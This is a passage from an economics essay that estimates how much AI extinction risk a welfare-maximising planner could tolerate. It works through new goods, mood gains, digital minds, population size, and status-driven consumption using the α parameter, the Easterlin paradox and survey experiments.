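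Between 1940 and 2024, the American value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by about 6 percent a year in current dollars. Trammell and Jones assume impatience of 1 percent and an average interest rate of 4.7 percent. Together, these figures imply that lifetime utility grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold over the period. Another way of estimating the VSL gives a fivefold rise, while conventional calculations with a fixed utility function give roughly a doubling.

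If AI multiplied utility by five again, a planner could accept an 80 percent risk of extinction for it in the one-off gamble, but the estimate of the first fivefold rise is too fragile to justify that risk. An error of one percentage point in any of the three inputs changes the estimated growth of utility by one point a year. If the right interest rate is 4 points above the Treasury bill rate, instead of the 1 point in the main calculation, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940.

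It is also strange that utility in their main series rises almost ninefold by 1980 and then falls by about a fifth, over the decades that brought personal computers, the internet and smartphones. The fall may be an artefact of the series switching in 1980 from Costa and Kahn's wage estimates to the Department of Transportation's figure. People may also pay more to avoid death for reasons other than a better life. Trammell and Jones mention a loss of belief in heaven, according to Faster, Please!

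Even if new goods did raise welfare fivefold, AI should get credit only for what it adds to ordinary growth. Suppose that new goods would raise utility from 6 to 14 70 years from now without AI, and that AI would bring the same goods today. The tolerable risk is then 43 percent if the planner discounts at 2 percent a year and 17 percent at 0.5 percent, compared with 57 percent if the goods would otherwise never arrive. A higher risk would be justified only if AI created goods that people could not invent for centuries, or raised the number of new goods relative to the quantity of old ones.

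Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, thinks both are possible. Robots that did everything at a hundred times human speed could fit a thousand years of inventions into ten, although some research steps have to happen in sequence. So far, AI's measured growth is mostly in the quantity of one kind of service. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that quality-adjusted AI output in the United States grew by more than 2,000 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent. If people can have enough AI services, as they can have enough light, then twenty times the quantity adds far less than twenty times the benefit.

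### Improving experience directly

Someone cured of chronic pain or depression gets more out of life at the same income. In the utility function, this multiplies the value of every year by a factor m:

U = m · (7 − 1/c).

At today's consumption, raising m by a sixth brings utility to 7, as much as infinite consumption would. That increase would move someone from 60 to 70 on a happiness scale where 0 is no better than death and 100 is the best possible life. In Killingsworth's phone data, people with ten times the income scored only about four points higher. If AI could safely lift everyone's mood by ten points, that could matter more than all the wealth it might create.

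In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores much larger changes, where people with mature technology can redesign their own minds and feel as happy as they choose. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider minds that run on computers and might experience far more wellbeing than any human does. Such minds could run faster than brains and experience many years in one calendar year, and their designers could extend their range of pleasure beyond what humans evolved to feel. The curvature of utility over consumption, γ, doesn't limit m, because γ describes how a given mind responds to more goods.

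Whether these gains belong in the planner's sum depends first on what utility measures. If it measures how good experiences feel, a drug that made everyone blissful would count in full. If it measures how far people get what they want, the drug would count only for those who wanted it, and many people would not want to be made content no matter what happened to them. Bostrom notes that such a drug could abolish boredom without making an uninteresting life interesting. A person might also change so much that the planner should regard the result as someone new, in which case the original person would have gained nothing.

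We can't infer the size of m from what people pay for safety. A higher m raises the value of being alive and the value of an extra dollar by the same proportion, so the ratio v stays at 6. A mind with ten times our capacity for happiness would make the same trade-offs between money and risk as we do. To say that its life contains ten times as much utility, the planner needs some other way to compare feelings across minds.

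Digital minds count only if they can feel, and nobody yet knows how to establish whether they can. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) defines value as what helps people and communities flourish, and does not assume that current AI systems have welfare. Credible evidence that they do would require revising whose flourishing counts.

That revision could also change the value assigned to extinction. The acceptance rule sets it at zero, but if the AI systems that replaced humanity had good lives, a planner who counted them equally with humans would give it a positive value. If that value were 3 on the scale where life today is 6, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 would rise from 14.3 to 25 percent. A planner who cares specifically about humanity would keep the value at zero.

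### More people

A ceiling on each person's utility puts no limit on the total, because the number of people can grow. If total consumption is C times today's and N times as many people share it equally, total utility at γ = 2 is

N · (7 − N/C) = 7N − N²/C.

This is the same formula as for new goods, with people in place of products. Doubling the population at today's living standard raises total utility from 6 to 12 and justifies a 50 percent risk of extinction, or 57 percent if consumption also becomes infinite. Population cancels out of Jones's simplest version of the gamble only because both choices lead to the same number of people.

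The formula can also give a higher total to a larger but poorer population. With no growth, the total is highest when three and a half times as many people each live on two sevenths of today's consumption, or about $11,400 a year. Each person's utility falls from 6 to 3.5, but the total rises from 6 to 12.25. This is a mild form of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A planner who cares about average utility, or who thinks that nobody benefits from being created, would ignore the extra people and return to the limit of 14.3 percent.

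For a planner who does count the extra people, the tolerable risk depends on whether humanity could reach the larger population without the gamble. If only this gamble could make the population a thousand times larger, the planner would accept a 99.9 percent chance of extinction. But if a more cautious society would get there a century later, accepting the gamble gains a hundred years of the larger population and puts all the later years at risk. If that future would last a billion years and the planner doesn't discount, the tolerable risk is only about one in ten million. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) makes this point, arguing that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

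In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider whether the value of a future keeps rising in proportion to its resources or levels off. If it levels off, the value of the whole future also has a ceiling. This ceiling would make the planner cautious only if today's world were already close to it. If today's world had a millionth of the greatest possible value, and only the gamble could deliver the rest, the planner would still accept almost any risk.

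Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if value is proportional to resources, a future full of happy people could still fall far short of the best one, because other uses of the same resources might produce many times as much value. A planner who takes the gamble for the sake of a vast future therefore also needs some confidence that the survivors would use its resources well. A society that waits still has a chance to make that more likely.

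## When wellbeing depends on having more than others

Every calculation so far assumes that people's utility depends only on what they have. If it also depends on what others have, growth that makes everyone richer is worth less to each person than the same gain would be if they alone received it, so it justifies a smaller risk of extinction.

Economists call a good positional if its value to the owner depends on having more or better than others. Houses are an example. According to Legal Planet's *The environment as a non positional good* (2010), people would rather own a $300,000 house in a city where the median is $200,000 than a $400,000 house where the median is $600,000. Envy may be part of the reason, but parents also want their children in the better schools, and only some schools can be better than average.

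In the extreme case, wellbeing depends on rank. *Priority and Position* reports that the soprano Maria Callas demanded one dollar more than the next highest-paid singer in any company she performed with. If two singers in the same company had insisted on those terms, no amount of money could have satisfied both.

### Dividing by what everyone else has

Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001), in *How Much Do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, use a model in which utility depends on c / c̄^α, where c is a person's own consumption, c̄ is average consumption and α is between 0 and 1. This α has nothing to do with the aversion to risk that has the same symbol in Epstein–Zin preferences. With log utility, the model becomes

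u = ū + log c − α · log c̄.

Doubling one person's consumption raises their utility by 0.69, but doubling everyone's raises each person's utility by only (1 − α) · 0.69. So α is the share of a person's gain that cancels out when everyone else's consumption doubles too.

If AI makes everyone 55 times as rich, a planner who ignores comparison (α = 0) accepts a 40 percent risk, as before. At α = 0.5, the utility gain halves from 4 to 2. Adding this to today's utility of 6 gives 8, so the tolerable risk is 2/8, or 25 percent. At α = 1, nobody is better off and the planner accepts no risk.

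| α | Tenfold rise | 55-fold rise | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.7% | 40.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 16.1% | 25.0% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 8.8% | 14.3% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Log utility has no upper bound if α is constant and below 1, but α may not be constant. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner (2013), in *Discounting and Relative Consumption*, think the evidence, though inconclusive, suggests that comparison with others matters more as people get richer. If α were 0.5 until people were ten times as rich as today and 1 after that, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 16.1 percent.

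Comparison matters less when γ is 2, because people are already close to the upper limit of utility. Raising α from 0 to 0.5 then lowers the tolerable risk for a 55-fold gain by only 1.5 percentage points, from 14.1 to 12.6 percent.

Relative standing matters far more if the gains are unequal. Under log utility, an extra dollar adds 1/c to the recipient's utility, but it also raises the average, which lowers everyone's combined utility by α/c̄. At α = 0.5, the loss exceeds the gain whenever the recipient already has more than twice the average. Daruvala, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2001) reach a similar result in *Measuring Hypothetical Grandparents' Preferences for Equality and Relative Standings*, using preferences estimated from an experiment. They find that extra income can lower total welfare even when it goes to people whose incomes are far from extreme.

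Suppose that AI raises average consumption 55-fold, but all of the increase goes to a tenth of the population, who become 541 times as rich. Nobody consumes less. At α = 0, the planner would accept a 9.5 percent risk of extinction for this. At α = 0.5, average utility falls from 6 to 4.6, and the planner would refuse the AI even if it carried no risk of extinction.

### Why people's own choices don't reveal the cancellation

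A worker deciding whether to work longer hours can ignore the effect on average consumption, because one person's spending barely changes it. The worker's marginal utility is therefore 1/c whatever α is. Studies of work or insurance could correctly find that γ is 1 and still overstate the benefit of a general rise in consumption, by a factor of two if α = 0.5.

The same problem affects the value of life. A logger who gives up pay for a safer job also falls behind the neighbours, so losing the pay hurts more than it would if everyone took the same cut. If people privately value a year of life at six years of consumption and α is 0.5, a year of life is worth twelve years of consumption that everyone gives up at once. A tax for AI safety would therefore hurt about half as much as people's individual choices suggest, provided that people don't also value safety relative to what others have.

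Comparison with others can also distort the estimate of γ. Suppose utility depends on the gap between a person's consumption and half the average, so that u = ū + log(c − 0.5 · c̄). If someone at the average loses 1 percent of their consumption, the gap shrinks by 2 percent, but if everyone loses 1 percent, it shrinks by only 1 percent. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner show that γ here is 2 for private choices and 1 for society as a whole.

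A planner who relied on the private figure would accept too much risk for small general gains in consumption and too little for large ones, because private choices suggest a ceiling on utility that doesn't exist in this model. With v at 6, the planner would accept a 7.7 percent risk for a doubling of consumption, when the right answer is 5.5 percent. For a 55-fold rise, the planner would accept 14.1 percent instead of 25 percent. Daruvala and colleagues found in a simple test that the ratio model explained people's answers better than a model based on the gap, but Alpizar and colleagues consider the question open.

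We can't infer the size of α from how much people save. If α is the same at every level of consumption, comparison with others removes the same share of the benefit of consumption every year. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner show that people's private discount rate then equals the socially optimal rate, even though everyone overestimates what consumption is worth.

### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country, but that average happiness in the United States had not clearly risen between 1946 and 1970, even though incomes grew a great deal. This became known as the Easterlin paradox. An α of 1 would explain it, because raising one person's income would then make that person happier, while raising everyone's would not.

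If doubling a person's income relative to others in their country is associated with half a point more happiness, and doubling the whole country's income with a quarter of a point more, then α is 0.5. In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers made this comparison with data from many more countries than Easterlin had. They found that satisfaction rose with income about as steeply between countries as within them, which implies an α near zero, though the United States remained an exception. Easterlin replied that happiness follows income through booms and recessions but not over periods of ten years or more.

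The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. Rich countries also have better hospitals and governments, which could make the estimated slope between countries too steep and α too low. And if people compare themselves with foreigners, part of the difference between countries reflects relative position and would disappear if AI made the whole world richer. On the other side, Alpizar and colleagues cite the criticism that people may judge their happiness by a standard that rises with income. Someone who answers "very happy" in a rich society would then be happier than someone who gives the same answer in a poor one, and happiness could rise even though the reported trend is flat.

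Erzo Luttmer (2005) matched about 10,000 Americans in a national survey to average earnings in their local area. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours reported being less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings lowered happiness about as much as an equally large fall in the household's own income, which implies an α close to 1. The survey interviewed the same people twice, so Luttmer could check whether unhappy people simply tended to live in rich areas. He concluded that this did not explain the result. Some of the effect may still come from higher local rents rather than from comparison with neighbours. Errors in reported income also make a person's own income look less important than it is, which inflates the estimate of α.

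### Choosing between imaginary societies

Experimenters can vary a person's own income and the average income separately by asking about imaginary societies. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at an American university whether they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Under the ratio model, the first option is better for anyone whose α is above one third, and 48 percent chose it. When asked about holidays, only about 20 percent preferred having one week while others had none to having two weeks while others had four.

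Daruvala and colleagues asked Swedish students to choose on behalf of an imaginary grandchild, to help them set aside their own circumstances. For example, the grandchild could earn $2,500 a month in a society where the average was $3,000, or $2,300 in one where the average was $2,000. Students who chose the second society gave up $200 a month to be above average, which implies an α of more than 0.2.

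Alpizar and colleagues used the same design with 325 students in Costa Rica. In one society the grandchild earned 300,000 colones a month, about $1,000, and the average was 360,000. In the other the average was 240,000, and the grandchild's income changed from question to question. A student who would give up 15,000 colones but not 30,000 to live in the second society has an α between 0.125 and 0.25. The average α was 0.45, which with log utility gives a tolerable risk of 27 percent for a 55-fold gain.

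Few students were close to this average. α was below 0.1 for 44 percent and above 1 for 31 percent, which suggests that many cared only about absolute income or only about rank. These may be their real preferences, but always choosing the higher income, or always the higher rank, is also an easy way to get through a tedious questionnaire, and some students may have wanted to see themselves as people who don't care about status. Another 13.5 percent gave inconsistent answers, which the researchers excluded.

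The students also chose between written figures, which made other people's insurance as visible as their cars. In real life, people rarely know how well their neighbours are insured, so the experiment may overstate how much they compare themselves with others on less visible goods like insurance. The results offer little support for the idea that α rises with wealth, since students with richer parents cared less about relative income.

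The evidence as a whole is consistent with almost any α from 0 to 1. The experiments are the most direct test, and they make both extremes unlikely for the average person, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.6 with any confidence. For a 55-fold gain under log utility, the tolerable risk is 32 percent if α is 0.3 and 21 percent if it is 0.6.

### What stays scarce when AI makes production cheap

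*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) distinguishes inputs that an economy can reproduce, such as computers and robots, from those it can't, such as land in the centre of Paris. It suggests that housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to other things. Ruan adds that minerals, human attention, care and legitimacy may also stay scarce.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that relative prices will rise for status, human connection and goods whose value depends on who made them. People pay extra for live theatre and handmade goods because nobody can mass-produce them. On this view, human work would survive in such fields because it is scarce, even though machines are more efficient.

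Whether spending moves toward scarce goods depends on how quickly the value of having more of the cheap ones falls. Suppose the price of an automated good falls to a quarter, and the value of a dollar spent elsewhere stays the same. If the curvature γ for that good is 2, people buy twice as much and spend half as much on it, which leaves more money to bid for houses. If γ is 0.5, they buy sixteen times as much and spend four times as much, which leaves less for houses. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) proves a version of this for a whole economy, in which automation raises the income from owning scarce things only if real spending on the automated good falls. When everyone is alike, that spending falls if γ is above 1.

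In the AI gamble, a high γ therefore limits the benefit of cheap goods and also shifts spending toward things whose supply AI can't increase. If everyone spends the extra money on the same seaside houses, prices rise and the owners get richer, but nobody gets a better view.

Making ownership more equal doesn't always make access to scarce goods more equal. Suppose half of the population owns most of the land and the other half owns most of the AI companies, so that the two groups can afford about the same. If a government then equalises land but not shares, the shareholders can afford more than the other group. Song shows that equalising one asset can increase inequality whenever the original inequalities offset each other.

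Not all scarce goods are positional. Energy, for example, keeps someone warm whether or not the neighbours have more of it. AI might relieve some shortages, for instance with faster transport that brings more land within reach of a city, but it can't put more than a tenth of the population in the top tenth of anything.

α would rise if people spent more of each extra dollar on positional goods. Alpizar and colleagues show that α for income is an average of the values for individual goods, weighted by how people spend an extra dollar. In their experiment, the median α was between 0.5 and 0.75 for cars and housing and below 0.25 for insurance and holidays. Suppose α is 0.75 for positional goods and 0.25 for everything else. If the share of an extra dollar spent on positional goods rises from 40 to 80 percent, overall α rises from 0.45 to 0.65. This lowers the tolerable risk for a 55-fold gain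 under log utility from 27 to 19 percent.

Governments could resist this shift with taxes. In a simple version of Alpizar and colleagues' model, the best tax on a good is

(α for the good − α for leisure) / (1 − α for the good).

The calculated tax on cars and housing is roughly 30 percent, or about 50 percent when excluding the students who gave the same answer throughout. With such a tax, people would spend more on things that benefit them regardless of what others have, and general growth would be worth more.

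### Health, comfort and achievement

A cure for migraine works just as well if everyone else gets it too. Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (*Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?*, 2007) put similar choices to a random sample of Swedes and found that income and cars were highly positional, while leisure and car safety were not. The leisure result fits the American answers about holidays, although about half of the Costa Rican students chose the positional option for holidays too.

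Gains in health and lifespan would therefore keep their value even if extra consumption brought only status. In Jones's model, halving mortality is enough by itself to justify a 25 percent risk of extinction. If the same AI also makes everyone 55 times as rich, the tolerable risk under log utility is 55 percent at α = 0, 44 percent at α = 0.5 and 25 percent at α = 1. New kinds of goods could also keep much of their value if, like antibiotics, they help people regardless of who else has them.

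Competition for status may produce things that people value. Bernard Mandeville argued in 1723 that conspicuous consumption made people work harder, and scientists who compete for a prize make discoveries that benefit everyone. This argument is weaker if AI makes most of the discoveries, since society would no longer need human rivalry for them. People might still enjoy competing, as chess players do although computers have beaten them for decades. They could also form more clubs and contests, so that more of them excel at something. That helps only if people care more about their rank in a small group than their rank in society, and Luttmer's finding about neighbours is some evidence that comparison is at least partly local.

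### Should a planner count envy?

A planner might think that resentment of other people's good fortune deserves no weight. It may seem to follow that the planner should set α to zero and accept a 40 percent risk for the 55-fold gain. But the ratio model with log utility can also be written as

u = ū + (1 − α) · log c + α · log(c / c̄).

The last term is the pleasure of being ahead of others or the pain of being behind. It is zero when everyone has the same consumption, however rich they are. A planner who drops this term still gets 25 percent at α = 0.5. To get 40 percent, the planner would have to ignore the pain of falling behind and count the pleasure of getting ahead for everyone at once, even though people can't all get ahead of each other.

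Whether the planner counts envy matters when the gains are unequal. In the example where a tenth of the population becomes 541 times as rich and everyone else's wealth stays the same, a planner with α = 0.5 who counts envy refuses the AI even if it carries no risk of extinction. A planner who drops the envy term accepts a risk of up to 5 percent.

Deleting the whole term goes too far if some of the harm doesn't come from envy. A family outbid by richer families for a home near a good school is worse off even if it doesn't envy them. Adam Smith observed that women in England needed better clothes than women in Scotland to appear in public without shame, and someone who can't afford the local standard may suffer without envying anyone. None of the estimates of α separates these losses from envy, so a planner who wants to ignore only envy doesn't know how much of α to remove.
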